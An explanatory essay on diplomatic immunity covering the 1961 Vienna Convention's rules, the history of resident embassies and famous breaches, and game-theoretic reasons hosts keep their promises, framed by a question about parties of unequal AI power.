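# Diplomacy and diplomatic immunity: how they hold without an enforcer, and whether they could hold between parties of very unequal AI power

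## What diplomatic immunity protects, and why its observance needs explaining

Diplomacy is the conduct of business between governments through official representatives. Much of it is done through resident embassies, which are permanent missions that one state keeps in another's capital. A diplomat represents the sending state and is hosted by the receiving state, or host. Almost every state both sends and receives diplomats. Diplomatic immunity is the common name for the protections that a host owes to foreign diplomats. The host's police may not arrest them, its courts may not try them, and its officials may not enter their embassy without permission.

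All this happens under what scholars of international relations call anarchy, the absence of a government above states. Anarchy in this sense can coexist with order, as diplomacy shows. The main rules are in the 53 articles of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). The United Nations' status list shows 193 parties, and the only UN members missing are Palau and South Sudan. In a 2009 introductory note for the UN's law library, also titled *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, Eileen Denza judges that the Convention may claim to be the most successful treaty from the UN's work on codifying international law, partly because states observe it so well.

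When delegates from 81 states met in Vienna in March 1961 to draft the treaty, they mostly wrote down existing custom. According to Denza, the central rules had been stable for more than two hundred years. That custom still governs states that have not joined the treaty, according to *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises*, a chapter of the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law.

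According to the treaty's preamble, diplomats have these protections so that their missions can work efficiently, not to benefit them as individuals. A mission represents its government, looks after its citizens abroad, negotiates, promotes friendly relations, and reports home on what it can lawfully learn about the host country. Ambassadors could hardly do this work freely if the host country could jail them, search them or ruin them in court.

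### The rules of the 1961 Convention

The main protections are inviolability and immunity from jurisdiction. Inviolability means that the host state may not arrest or search a protected person, or enter or search a protected place, and must protect both from others. Immunity from jurisdiction means that local courts may not try a diplomat unless the sending state waives immunity or a listed exception applies.

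Neither puts diplomats above the law. Article 41 of the Convention requires everyone with immunity to respect local law and stay out of the host's internal affairs. The Restatement distinguishes a state's power to make law for people from its powers to try them and to enforce the law against them. A speeding ambassador breaks the host's traffic law like anyone else, but the host lacks the usual means of holding the ambassador accountable.

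One of the two protections can apply where the other does not. Suppose a diplomat privately owns a flat in the host country and someone sues over the title. A local court may hear the case, because disputes over private land are one of the exceptions to immunity, but bailiffs may not carry out the judgment if doing so would infringe the inviolability of the diplomat's person or residence. A US appeals court has held that inviolability even prevents anyone from serving court papers on a diplomat.

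Under Article 2, states open diplomatic relations and permanent missions only by mutual consent. The host can reject a proposed ambassador without giving reasons, and it can insist that a mission stay within a reasonable size. Its later restraint is a little less surprising because it didn't have to accept the embassy and knew the terms when it did.

Once the embassy is open, Article 22 makes the premises inviolable. The host's agents may enter only if the head of the mission agrees, and Denza notes that this holds even in an emergency or when the mission is abusing its protection. The host must also take all appropriate steps to keep intruders out, so a government that stands aside while a crowd storms an embassy has broken the rule. Article 24 protects the archives and documents "at any time and wherever they may be", so a file that a diplomat leaves in a taxi is still protected.

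Denza thinks that secure communication is probably the most essential protection. Under Article 27, a mission may write home in code and send couriers, whom the host may not detain. The diplomatic bag, meaning the marked packages in which a mission sends its papers, may contain only documents and articles for official use, but the host may not open it or hold it back even on suspicion. Under older custom, a suspicious host could challenge the courier, and the sending state then either took the bag back unopened or let officials of both states supervise an inspection. Some governments still wanted a right of that kind, and in 1971 Bahrain reserved the right to open a bag on serious grounds. The Soviet Union and the United States both objected despite their rivalry, as did more than a dozen other states, according to the entry *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* in the Dutch government's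 Treaty Database.

Article 29 prohibits "any form of arrest or detention" of a diplomat and obliges the host state to prevent attacks on them. The diplomat's home has the same protection as the embassy, and family members in the household share nearly all of these protections.

Article 31 gives diplomats complete immunity from criminal trial. Their immunity from civil suits has three exceptions, which concern private land, inheritances and outside business. Junior staff such as secretaries and translators have the same criminal immunity but weaker civil protection, because of a British compromise at the conference. A driver can therefore sue an embassy secretary who hits him while off duty, but could not sue an ambassador who did the same.

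Finally, the immunity belongs to the sending state, so the diplomat cannot waive it. Under Article 32, the state can waive it but must do so expressly. If the state waives immunity to let a civil suit against its diplomat go ahead, the winner still cannot enforce the judgment without a separate waiver.

### A diplomat suspected of a serious crime

Suppose that police in a capital city come to suspect an embassy's first secretary of stabbing a man to death in a private quarrel.

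If officers arrive during the attack, they may step in. The International Court of Justice, in *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), accepted that police may briefly arrest a diplomat caught in the act to prevent the crime. That power ends once the danger has passed. The police may not hold the diplomat for questioning, search the diplomat's home, or compel testimony. They can still gather evidence elsewhere, and the host's foreign ministry can ask the sending state for a waiver. According to the Restatement, the US State Department's policy is to request one whenever a prosecutor advises that charges would be brought if not for the immunity.

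The sending state may waive immunity, which allows a local court to try the case. If it refuses, it may prosecute the diplomat at home, since the Convention leaves diplomats subject to the courts of their own country, or it may do nothing.

The host can then declare the diplomat persona non grata, or unwelcome. Article 9 lets it do this at any time and without giving a reason, and the sending state must then recall the person or end their functions at the mission. US policy is to require departure whenever a sending state refuses a waiver for a serious crime. A diplomat who tries to stay soon loses all protection, because the host may stop recognising them as a member of the mission. The Court called these means "entirely efficacious" for that reason. They are effective at getting the person out of the country, but the dead man's family may never see a trial. The suspect could still be prosecuted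 if they came back after the posting ended, because immunity then continues only for official acts, and a stabbing in a private quarrel is not one.

The host's freedom to give no reasons matters because much of what angers a host is hard to prove. Diplomats have a right to observe and report, and the Court acknowledged that it is difficult to determine exactly when that becomes espionage. Article 9 lets a government act without settling the question. It also lets governments use expulsion in disputes that don't involve crime. In August 2026 Russia expelled a member of the Romanian embassy's staff in what its foreign ministry described as a response to Romania's expulsion of a Russian embassy employee in July, according to Xinhua's *Russia declares Romanian embassy staff member persona non grata* (2026). Even North Korea used this lawful remedy in November, when it gave the head of Switzerland's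 newly opened office in Pyongyang 48 hours to leave, as The Korea Times reported in *North Korea declares Swiss diplomat persona non grata, orders him to leave* (2026).

If the trouble goes beyond one person, the host can break off diplomatic relations and close the whole mission. Britain did so in 1984, after a shot from the Libyan mission in London killed a policewoman. Everyone inside, presumably including the killer, then left England under immunity. After a break in relations, Articles 44 and 45 still require the host to help the diplomats leave and to protect the empty building and its archives, even in armed conflict.

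So the host can escalate its response, but only by making requests or sending people away. It may never seize them, even when its grievance is genuine. The Court described diplomatic law as "a self-contained régime", meaning that the rules already include the remedies for their own abuse.

### The puzzle

An embassy is a small group of people, mostly unarmed, in a building surrounded by another state's police. The host state could seize them at any time, and there is no world police force to stop it. It often has some reason to do so. The public may want a crime punished, the intelligence service may want the secret messages in the cipher room, or a few captives may be useful in a dispute.

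The International Court of Justice can rule on disputes under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but its compulsory jurisdiction is set out in a separate agreement that states can choose not to join. About seventy states are bound by that agreement, on a count of the Treaty Database's list for the *Optional Protocol to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, compared with 193 for the Convention. China and Russia never joined the protocol, and the United States withdrew in October 2018, after Palestine had used it to bring a case against the US. States can also ignore the Court's rulings, as Iran did when the Court ordered it to release the hostages in the US embassy in Tehran.

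Yet hosts nearly always leave the envoys alone. This needs explaining mainly when a government would gain something by breaking the rule and holds back anyway. On most days it has no wish to arrest any diplomat, so its restraint proves little. Governments also observe some rules better than others. Denza writes that before 1961, states that interfered with each other's dispatches did so covertly and denied it if discovered. A government that would never jail an ambassador may well read the ambassador's mail. Observance is hardest to explain for the rules that physically protect persons and buildings, where everyone can see a breach.

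### Three questions

People who ask why diplomatic immunity works tend to run several questions together.

- Why did the practice arise?
- Why do governments keep it now?
- Does keeping it depend on rough equality of power?

A custom can outlive the beliefs that started it if there is another reason to keep it, and diplomatic immunity may have done so. In Denza's account, the safety of heralds was originally a matter of religious scruple, while the modern Convention owes much of its success to reciprocity, the practice of treating another state's envoys as it treats one's own. Article 47 of the Convention makes room for reciprocity. It forbids a host to discriminate between states, but does not count it as discrimination to apply a rule restrictively to a state that applies the same rule restrictively to the host's own mission.

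Reciprocity also makes the question about unequal power hard. Nauru's ambassador legally has the same immunity as China's, but in practice reciprocity requires each side to have something the other can retaliate against. Denza stresses that every state both sends and receives diplomats, who are "in a sense hostages", so there was no general conflict of interest between opposing groups of states at the Vienna conference.

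The one exception concerned technology. In 1961 only the technically advanced states operated radio transmitters in their embassies. Other governments feared that foreign missions would use them to broadcast propaganda from buildings that no local official could enter. A committee of the conference voted, against the wishes of all the major states, for wording that might have implied a right of inspection. The final text omits that wording but requires the host's consent to a transmitter. The episode was small, but states' interests divided along the same line as their capabilities. The division could be much larger if one state or company gains far more power from artificial intelligence than its rivals.

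No single kind of evidence settles all three questions. The historical record mainly helps explain how the practice arose and whether it survived when beliefs and the balance of power changed, though so much changed at once that causes are hard to separate. Formal theory can show that a host with no authority above it could still do best by keeping its word, and under what assumptions, but not whether real governments reason that way. Breaches are useful because they reveal the consequences a violator faces, but they are few, and the famous ones became famous because they were unusual.

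Counts of incidents help measure how often diplomatic immunity is observed, but only as far as governments report what happens. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but their stakes are small and their settings artificial. The most direct evidence on whether immunity depends on equal power comes from dealings in which one side could have crushed the other. The questions in those cases are whether the weaker side's envoys were safe and, if so, whether their safety depended on anything their own government could do.

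## The historical record: how embassies and the safety of envoys became settled practice

Rulers sent envoys long before they kept resident embassies. The dissertation *Diplomatic immunity* takes its early evidence from the Amarna Age, the fourteenth century BC, when the kings of Egypt corresponded with their neighbours on clay tablets. Resident embassies are only about six hundred years old. When they began, jurists taught that a host could try an ambassador for plotting against it. The rule that a host may not try an ambassador, even for this, came later.

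### Heralds and envoys on a single errand

In ancient Greece, religion protected the heralds who carried messages between cities and armies, but this protection sometimes failed. Herodotus tells in his *Histories* how the Spartans threw the heralds of the Persian king Darius down a well. When their sacrifices then kept giving bad omens, the Spartans blamed the anger of Talthybius, a legendary herald with a shrine in Sparta. The Persians had not demanded a remedy, but fear of the gods led the Spartans to offer one, and two of them volunteered to go to Persia and die in atonement. Darius's son Xerxes sent them home unharmed, because he would not copy a crime against the customs of all mankind.

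Roman law also treated envoys as sacred. The Digest, a sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writing, records a practice of surrendering to the enemy anyone who struck its envoy. Italian jurists began to write about embassies in the late twelfth century. Fedele (2021) writes in *Plurality of diplomatic agents in premodern literature on the ambassador* that they had little to build on, because the Roman texts rarely dealt with embassies and the terms and practices of the jurists' own day varied widely.

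A medieval envoy usually went abroad on one errand, such as negotiating a treaty or a royal marriage, and then came home. *Renaissance Diplomacy* (Mattingly, 1955), the classic account of his legal position, draws heavily on a 1436 treatise by the French churchman Bernard du Rosier. Throughout the mission, nobody was allowed to arrest the envoy, tax the goods he needed or sue him over earlier debts. These protections applied in every territory he crossed, although an envoy passing through states at war had to ask for a safe-conduct, a ruler's promise of unharmed passage. The penalty for striking him was death. Church lawyers also wanted to excommunicate offenders, but they and Rosier relied mostly on local rulers and public opinion for enforcement. Mattingly finds remarkably few breaches in a violent century, though this is his impression and not a count.

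Despite this protection, a prince could try a foreign envoy for murder, theft, espionage or conspiracy committed during the mission, which modern law forbids. Rosier and his contemporaries regarded an ambassador as an officer of all Christendom whose job was to work for peace. An envoy who plotted against his host had abandoned that office and lost its protection, just as a tax collector who turned to blackmail could not use his position as a defense. In theory, the prince who tried him was applying a law common to all Christian rulers.

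### Resident agents among the Italian states

Permanent missions developed in northern and central Italy. After the popes moved to Avignon in the early fourteenth century and the German emperors lost control of the peninsula, no higher authority could keep order there. Many cities fell to rulers who had seized power by force and could be overthrown by force. Exiles plotted against them from across the border and rival cities were close by, so these rulers constantly needed to know what their neighbours intended.

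Italians already valued regular news. Consuls, who looked after colonies of merchants abroad, reported to Venice and Genoa on politics as well as trade. The branch managers of the Tuscan and Lombard banks, who lent money to princes and could talk to them, also reported home on both.

The first resident agent that Mattingly found in published records represented Luigi Gonzaga, the ruler of Mantua, at the emperor's court before 1341. From 1375 to 1379 Mantua and Milan each kept an agent at the other's court. They negotiated and reported much as later ambassadors did, but nobody called them ambassadors and they almost certainly had no diplomatic status. They were liaison officers between temporary allies. The earliest demonstrable exchange of fully accredited residents ran from about 1425 to 1432, between Filippo Maria Visconti, duke of Milan, and Sigismund, king of Hungary and emperor-elect.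 The exchange came out of an alliance against Venice and ended when the alliance did.

Hosts had reason to be wary of resident envoys. Filippo Maria's father, Giangaleazzo, had kept residents in Pisa and Siena who helped bring both republics under his rule. Mattingly suspects that this is why Filippo Maria seems to have had no residents in other Italian cities until his last years.

Tyrants could experiment with resident envoys more easily than republics could. A duke could send a confidential agent with a private letter of introduction, pay him with his own money and disown him if things went wrong. In Venice or Florence, committees oversaw foreign policy and the salary came from public funds, so a resident had to be official from the start. The republics were slower to adopt the practice, but once they did, they sped up the change from informal agent to recognised ambassador.

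In the war over the Milanese succession (1452–54), resident ambassadors linked the members of two opposing leagues, and most of the main powers also had one in Rome, where Pope Nicholas V was trying to mediate. Venice and Milan made the Peace of Lodi in 1454, and a general Italian league soon followed. Its members promised to consult at once about any threat of war, but they set up no formal means of doing so. Earlier allies had called their residents home when a war ended, but the league's members sent more. In Mattingly's account, resident ambassadors were extremely rare in 1440 and commonplace throughout Italy by 1460.

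Mattingly explains this partly by the need to consult and partly by distrust. Each of the larger governments still hoped to take territory and assumed the others did too. Italy had six more wars in the next forty years. In at least one crisis, over Milan in 1476, the residents reported the major powers' attitudes so promptly that would-be aggressors held back.

### The dispute over Mattingly's account

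Later historians accept much of this evidence but doubt the story Mattingly built from it, in which the resident ambassador was the instrument of a new kind of state. In *Office of Ambassador* (2017, first published in 1967), Queller calls Mattingly "amazingly accurate" but criticises his emphasis on resident ambassadors.

The disagreement is partly about dates. Riccardo Fubini, a historian of Florence, argues that prolonged Florentine embassies became possible only after 1480, when Lorenzo de' Medici had gained full power, and that they linked regimes that needed each other's support in a crisis. Frigo (2000), in *Politics and Diplomacy in Early Modern Italy*, extends the point to other Italian states. Frigo describes fifteenth-century diplomacy as a web of changing alliances and finds that diplomacy became a permanent branch of government only in the second half of the sixteenth century,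 after France and Spain stopped fighting over Italy in 1559.

That is about a century later than Mattingly's date, but Mattingly counted residents at their posts, while Frigo looks for a system with offices and settled procedures that would outlast a particular duke or alliance. Residents could have been common in 1460 while every one of them still depended on an alliance that might soon collapse.

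The other objection is that states were never the only senders of envoys. *Multilayered networks*, a survey of Italian diplomacy from 1350 to 1520, finds recognised envoys from lords, small towns and Alpine communities as well as from kingdoms and republics. Factions and trading companies also had their own dealings abroad. A closed circle of major powers, meeting mostly in a few capitals, pushed many of the others aside only in the last two decades of the fifteenth century. So jurists first worked out protection for envoys for parties that differed greatly in size and legal standing, not for sovereign equals.

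The revision also adds a motive for receiving ambassadors. The chapter *Renaissance diplomacy* (2012) summarises Fubini's argument that new governments needed recognition from their own subjects and from outsiders. An ambassador's presence helped to provide it. A ruler with a doubtful title therefore had something to gain from receiving ambassadors, whatever message they brought.

### The spread north

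Italian rulers spread the practice of keeping resident ambassadors beyond Italy when they sought foreign protectors. By 1493 Ludovico Sforza of Milan had residents in Spain, England, France and the Habsburg court, and Naples and Venice soon followed. Ferdinand of Aragon built the first large network outside Italy, and other monarchs copied it with mixed success. Maximilian of Austria sent residents to four capitals by the end of 1496, then lost nearly all of them within a few years because he quarrelled with his allies and did not pay his ambassadors. England's first resident at a secular court, John Stile, took up his post in 1505 in Spain, where Ferdinand thought him a fool and repeatedly deceived him.

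Permanent embassies were not inevitable. In *Diplomatic culture in early modern Rome*, Osborne stresses that governments weighed the expense and politics of each one. Even in Rome, the busiest diplomatic city in Europe, ambassadors mostly rented their houses. Spain bought a permanent building there in 1647, and France used one from 1661. Osborne knows of no earlier examples anywhere in Europe.

By 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years War, resident missions were normal among the larger powers of western Europe, Catholic and Protestant. But the pope's representative at the peace talks refused to meet the Dutch because they were Protestants, and Osborne has found no Protestant ambassador of full rank in papal Rome before the early nineteenth century. The Ottoman and Chinese courts received envoys on their own terms.

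### Disputes that changed the rules

Resident ambassadors fitted badly into rules made for short visits. A medieval host paid for an envoy's keep, so the envoy had little reason to run up debts. A resident lived abroad for years, often without his salary, and his job included finding out what his host wanted to hide. In the early 1500s Henry VII of England had to step in to stop creditors from having the Spanish and Habsburg ambassadors arrested. According to Mattingly, such ambassadors escaped arrest through the prince's favour, because the law was against them.

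#### The murders of 1541

In July 1541 two agents of Francis I of France were travelling by boat through the duchy of Milan, which belonged to the emperor Charles V. Antonio Rincón, a Spaniard in French service, was going to the Ottoman sultan, and Cesare Fregoso, a Genoese exile, to Venice. Imperial soldiers ambushed and killed them near Pavia, despite a truce between France and the emperor. In *Jus gentium e diritto di legazione in età moderna*, a study of the law on envoys in transit, De Giudici (2024) thinks that the marquis del Vasto, Charles's governor in Milan, very probably ordered the killing, perhaps with the emperor's consent. After searchers found the bodies that autumn, Francis protested to the courts of Europe, and in June 1542 he declared war.

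Charles's defenders pointed out that Rincón was the emperor's own subject and that Fregoso came from a city under imperial protection. The two men had no safe-conduct, had chosen a route on which they hoped to pass unnoticed, and were working for an alliance with the Ottomans against Charles. The duchy was also a third state, which had neither sent the men nor agreed to receive them. Jurists argued over these points for two centuries, but De Giudici finds that they kept affirming the general principle that envoys must be safe.

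Charles, in effect, did the same. He claimed that lawless soldiers had mistaken the pair for merchants dodging customs duties. Mattingly notes that sixteenth-century rulers who harmed envoys in transit always offered an excuse of this kind and never asserted a right to do it. The war is weaker evidence that breaches had consequences, because Francis wanted Milan for himself and some writers suspected that he used the murders as a pretext.

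#### Mendoza's expulsion, 1584

In November 1583 the English government arrested Francis Throckmorton over a plot to replace Elizabeth I with Mary, Queen of Scots, with the help of an invading army. The Spanish ambassador, Bernardino de Mendoza, was deeply involved, and Mattingly has no doubt that Philip II of Spain approved. Elizabeth could have put Mendoza on trial under the medieval rule, which English lawyers still accepted. Feingold recalls in *What's in a Date?* that five of them had considered the similar case of a Scottish envoy twelve years earlier and answered that an ambassador who stirred up rebellion lost his privileges.

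This time the court consulted Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist at Oxford, and his colleague Jean Hotman. *Balance of Power and Freedom of the Seas* describes Gentili as a strong supporter of diplomatic immunity and calls his opinion crucial to the decision to expel Mendoza. His advice may also have been convenient, since a trial would have gravely provoked the most powerful king in Europe. Gentili published a treatise on embassies the next year.

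Governments that expelled an ambassador in this way commonly said they were sending him home for punishment. Few can have believed this when the ambassador had acted on orders. A Venetian dispatch of 1 May 1584, printed in Brown's *Venice*, reports that Mendoza was back in Spain and waiting for an audience with Philip. Philip soon made him ambassador to France.

The law on an ambassador's companions was still unsettled. In 1654 England executed the Portuguese ambassador's brother for a killing in London. Richard Zouche, a jurist involved in the case, wrote that England could only have sent an ambassador home for trial, but that the brother had no such privilege.

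#### Matveyev's arrest, 1708

London bailiffs arrested the Russian ambassador, Andrey Matveyev, in 1708 on behalf of his creditors. He got out on bail and left the country without presenting the letters that should have formally ended his mission. According to William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), Peter the Great demanded the immediate execution of the sheriff and everyone else responsible. Queen Anne replied that she could not punish anyone except under the law of the land.

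Parliament therefore changed the law with the Diplomatic Privileges Act, which received royal assent in April 1709. The Act voided civil proceedings against ambassadors and their servants, and made anyone who brought or enforced such a suit a violator of the law of nations, liable to punishment. The government also sent the tsar an illuminated copy of the Act.

The case showed that the queen's promise to protect ambassadors meant little if a tradesman could have one locked up. She had not ordered the arrest and had no use for it. The Act bound tradesmen too, but it also led to abuses, because foreign ministers could shield debtors from arrest by claiming them as servants. British governments often let dubious claims pass to keep on good terms with the ambassador's court.

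The Act also did not settle what to do about ambassadors who plotted against the government. In January 1717 the government arrested the Swedish ambassador, Carl Gyllenborg, after the Post Office deciphered his letters about backing an uprising against George I, according to *1717*, an online history of the affair from 1723 Constitutions.

### Three justifications for immunity

Jurists had three main explanations for why an ambassador should be beyond the reach of local courts:

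- The ambassador stands for the sovereign who sent him.
- The embassy counts as foreign soil.
- The ambassador's work requires it.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave three justifications for diplomatic immunity in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). The first two were legal fictions that treat ambassadors as the persons of those who send them and as being outside the territory where they live. The third was practical. Justice would seem to require the same penalty for an ambassador's crime as for anyone else's, but the sending and receiving rulers usually have different and often opposite interests, so an ambassador who had to answer to the host would never be secure. Grotius concluded that the safety of ambassadors as a class matters more than punishing a guilty one.

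The idea that an ambassador stands for the sovereign explains why rulers took an insult to an envoy personally, and why they fought over whose envoy walked first in a procession. It explains less well why an embassy's cook or courier should be protected, since neither represents the sovereign. It also leaves unclear why an ambassador should be protected from claims over private debts.

Exterritoriality, the jurists' term for treating an embassy as foreign soil, gives a simple reason for keeping the police out, but taken literally it would justify too much immunity. In seventeenth-century Rome and Madrid, ambassadors claimed immunity for the streets around their houses, where debtors and smugglers gathered because local officers could not follow them. Pope Innocent XI issued a bull against these privileged quarters in 1687.

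If immunity is justified by the ambassador's work, it can be limited to what that work needs. Cornelius van Bynkershoek, a Dutch judge, wrote *De foro legatorum* (1721) after a dispute over an envoy's debts in The Hague. He argued that ambassadors answer to their own sovereign's courts, but that creditors could seize goods an envoy held as a private trader and that embassies should not shelter criminals.

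Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist and diplomat, gave the fullest version in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He argued that ambassadors could be harassed on any pretext if local courts could summon them, and that officers could read their papers if they could search their houses. He also argued that envoys should have safe passage through third countries if their journey was harmless, which De Giudici considers an original answer to the problem of 1541.

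The weakness of this argument is that someone has to decide what the work needs, and the two governments may disagree. Still, it has lasted better than the other arguments, and the preamble to the 1961 Convention relies on it.

All three justifications mostly came after the practice they justified. Mattingly finds that governments were already conceding wider immunities than legal theory warranted. Ambassadors pressed for at least as much as their predecessors and rivals had received, and a host who had done one embassy a favour found it hard to refuse the same favour to the next. These favours became custom, and jurists then looked for a principle to justify them.

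### What caused the change

The best-supported explanation for resident embassies is that rulers wanted news. The practice appeared where rulers were most insecure and already had bankers and consuls writing home. Co-ordinating alliances mattered too, since nearly all the early exchanges were between partners in a war. These motives explain why rulers sent envoys, but not why a host tolerated a foreign agent who was there partly to spy, except that the host might also want an ally or a convenient way to reach another ruler.

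Fear of reprisal only partly explains why hosts protected early resident ambassadors, because many early embassies ran in only one direction. The popes received residents for most of the fifteenth century and sent none. Louis XII of France had hardly any outside Italy, though Spain and Austria sent residents to him. A host that sent no resident in return had none to lose, but it could still lose an ally, provoke a war or endanger its own special envoys, which everyone sent. Retaliation in kind became a more plausible safeguard in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, as exchanges became mutual.

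The Reformation came closest to testing whether the system depended on shared faith. Medieval jurists had justified immunity by an ambassador's duty to Christendom, but after about 1550 Christendom was no longer united. Protestant ambassadors insisted on holding their own services, which their Catholic hosts regarded as heresy and close to treason. Catholic ambassadors in Protestant capitals raised the same problem. Bishops protested, and mobs gathered outside embassy chapels in London and Paris.

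Immunity grew after Europe's religious split, which suggests that it did not rest mainly on common belief. By the early seventeenth century Catholic and Protestant powers were exchanging resident ambassadors again, and each let the other's chaplain hold services inside the embassy that were illegal outside it. Hardly any treaties or court rulings covered this practice. Mattingly argues that the loss of a common law pushed hosts towards wider immunity, because a Catholic court could no longer claim to judge a Protestant ambassador by rules that both sides accepted, so it had to either leave him alone or do without him.

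For several decades some governments did without resident ambassadors. A quarrel over worship helped to close the English embassy in Spain in 1568, and the Italian states kept Protestant residents out for the rest of the century. This makes the survival of immunity a little less impressive, because the governments most likely to mistreat each other's ambassadors often hadn't exchanged any. Still, when these governments wanted embassies again, they restored the ambassadors' privileges too, evidently because they could not have one without the other.

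Concern for rank was better able to survive the end of religious unity. Catholic and Protestant rulers alike treated their ambassadors' honour as their own and compared how other courts received them. This competition helps explain why privileges spread and hosts rarely cut them back. It does not show that hosts would have honoured these privileges if mistreating an ambassador had carried no consequences, since an insulted king could usually retaliate.

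### What the archives leave out

Our knowledge of this history depends on which documents survived. Mantua looks like a pioneer partly because its archives are in good condition. Many of Milan's early records were lost in 1447, when republicans tore down the ducal castle. Historians know of Giangaleazzo Visconti's residents largely from the letters of his enemies, who called them his spies. Informal agents carried no credentials, and a discreet one might leave no record.

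For later periods, the problem may instead be too many sources. Frigo thinks the study of Italian diplomacy may have suffered from this, and observes that scholars have relied most on the Venetian and papal archives. Venice and the papacy had unusually developed diplomatic services. The envoys of small towns and minor lords are harder to trace, and so is the treatment of grooms and couriers, who were easier to hurt than ambassadors and whose mistreatment was less likely to cause a protest.

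Disputes also left far more records than good behaviour did. An ambassador who served undisturbed for ten years gave lawyers no case to discuss, so we can't reliably estimate how often hosts broke the rules before modern records. Even accounts of the famous cases were written to support an argument. De Giudici shows that jurists who cited the murders of 1541 chose details that suited the ruler they favoured, Francis or Charles, and the doctrine they wanted to prove.

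## Why a host would keep its promise: the theories and a worked example

A host has usually had several reasons to leave an ambassador alone, and the historical record rarely shows which of them mattered. Theorists can take the reasons one at a time and ask whether each would be enough. They have offered five main ones:

- The host needs the embassy as a channel to the other government.
- It expects to deal with that government for years to come.
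- Its own diplomats are within the other government's reach.
- Other governments are watching.
- Its leaders and officials see respect for diplomats as part of belonging to a society of states.

Suppose a host government's most dangerous opponent lives in exile, and the country sheltering the exile has an embassy in the host's capital. The host's police could seize the embassy's staff in an hour, and the host might be able to trade them for the exile. What would stop it?

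### The value of the channel

Embassies are useful to hosts as well as to the governments that send them. The host in the example can use the embassy to find out what the other government would accept, to pass on a warning or to arrange a visit. A jailed ambassador is little use for any of this. If these uses are worth more to the host than the exile, it will hold back even if it has promised nothing. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner call this "coincidence of interest", meaning that each state does what suits it anyway and the result looks like obedience to a rule.

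A host's wish to keep a channel open to the other government probably explains much everyday restraint, but it doesn't explain all the rules. Arresting an embassy typist for a stabbing would hardly interrupt the ambassador's messages, yet the typist is immune too. Restraint at the end of diplomatic relations is even harder to explain this way, because once a host has decided to close an embassy, the channel is about to disappear anyway. Britain still let everyone in the Libyan mission leave in 1984, but it had its own embassy staff in Tripoli to think about.

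A few diplomatic rules are more or less self-enforcing. Ambassadors used to quarrel bitterly over precedence, which brought access to the sovereign as well as ceremonial honours. As Denza recounts, the Congress of Vienna settled this in 1815 by ranking heads of mission by when they had arrived at their posts. Game theorists would call this a coordination problem, in which the parties care more about all having the same rule than about which rule it is. Once everyone knew the order, a host had little to gain by departing from it. Inviolability is different because the host in the example has something to gain by violating it.

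### Two governments that keep dealing with each other

Goldsmith and Posner use the prisoner's dilemma for cases in which a state would gain from a breach. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. *The Customary International Law Game* (Norman and Trachtman 2005), a reply to Goldsmith and Posner, illustrates the game with the payoffs below, applied here to two governments that host each other's embassies.

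| | B respects A's embassy | B violates A's embassy |
|---|---|---|
| **A respects B's embassy** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A violates B's embassy** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B behaves, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by behaving. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by behaving. So A cheats either way. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each if both had behaved.

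That is the result if they play once, but embassies stay for decades. Suppose that B respects A's embassy until A breaks the rule, then never respects it again. If A breaks the rule, it gains one extra point this year and loses one point in every later year. Whether A gains overall depends on how much it cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the weight a player puts on next year compared with this year. A government with a δ of 0.75 values a benefit next year at three-quarters of the same benefit now.

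The later losses add up to S = δ + δ² + δ³ + .... Multiplying every term by δ gives the same series without its first term, so S − δS = δ, and S = δ/(1 − δ). This is at least 1 whenever δ is at least one half, so a government that gives next year at least half the weight of this year does best to leave the embassy alone.

The argument fails if both governments know when their dealings will end. In the final year neither has future dealings to protect, so both cheat. Since they will cheat then, they have no reason to behave the year before, and so on back to the start. Governments rarely know such a date, but on the eve of a war they may have a good idea of it, and that is when, according to the theory, diplomats are least protected.

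It also matters how the victim responds. Norman and Trachtman compare three strategies:

- **Grim trigger** means never cooperating again after a single breach. The penalty is severe but hard to believe in, because once the quarrel is over both sides would gain from letting bygones be bygones.
- **Tit-for-tat** means answering one breach with one breach. Norman and Trachtman reject it because a single violation can set off an endless alternation of cheating and behaving.
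- **Penance** means that the violator has to behave for a while as the victim mistreats it, after which both go back to normal.

They see a form of penance in the rules on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. Under these rules, an injured state may respond only to get the wrong stopped and repaired, and its response must be proportionate to the injury.

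Goldsmith and Posner conclude that diplomatic immunity looks like a universal custom but is many separate bargains between pairs of states, plus some coincidence of interest and some coercion. Coercion protects a strong state's envoys in a weak state, because the host is afraid of the strong state, but it doesn't protect a weak state's envoys in a strong state's capital. The bargains can protect those envoys, but only if, year after year, the strong state wants something from the weak one.

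### Diplomats as hostages

A host that raids an embassy may also suffer a more immediate loss, because its own diplomats may be living in the victim's capital, where the victim can retaliate against them. For this reason, Denza calls a state's representatives abroad "in a sense hostages". She adds that they may face retaliation even for minor restrictions their own state places on privileges or protocol, so a victim can match its response to the offence.

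Someone might want to give a hostage because it makes their promise believable. The economist Thomas Schelling explains this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), beginning with the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among a company's privileges. No company enjoys being sued, but few people would lend money to one that could not be. A kidnapper who wants to release his victim has no such assurance. The victim would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither of them can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling's grim solution is for the victim to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it if the victim broke the promise.

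Ancient rulers used people for this purpose. In 168 BC Perseus, king of Macedon, wanted the Illyrian king Genthius as an ally against Rome. The Greek historian Polybius described each step of their exchange, and *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World* considers his the fullest surviving account of how such an exchange worked. Genthius swore an oath and sent hostages. Perseus then swore his own oath, accepted the hostages and sent some of his own. He waited until then to release the money he had promised to Genthius's envoy.

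The precautions did not protect Genthius. According to the Roman historian Livy, he soon arrested two Roman envoys, which ended his chance of peace with Rome. Perseus saw that he no longer had to pay for the alliance and recalled most of the money while it was still on the road. Genthius held Macedonian hostages, but presumably he now needed Perseus too much to harm them.

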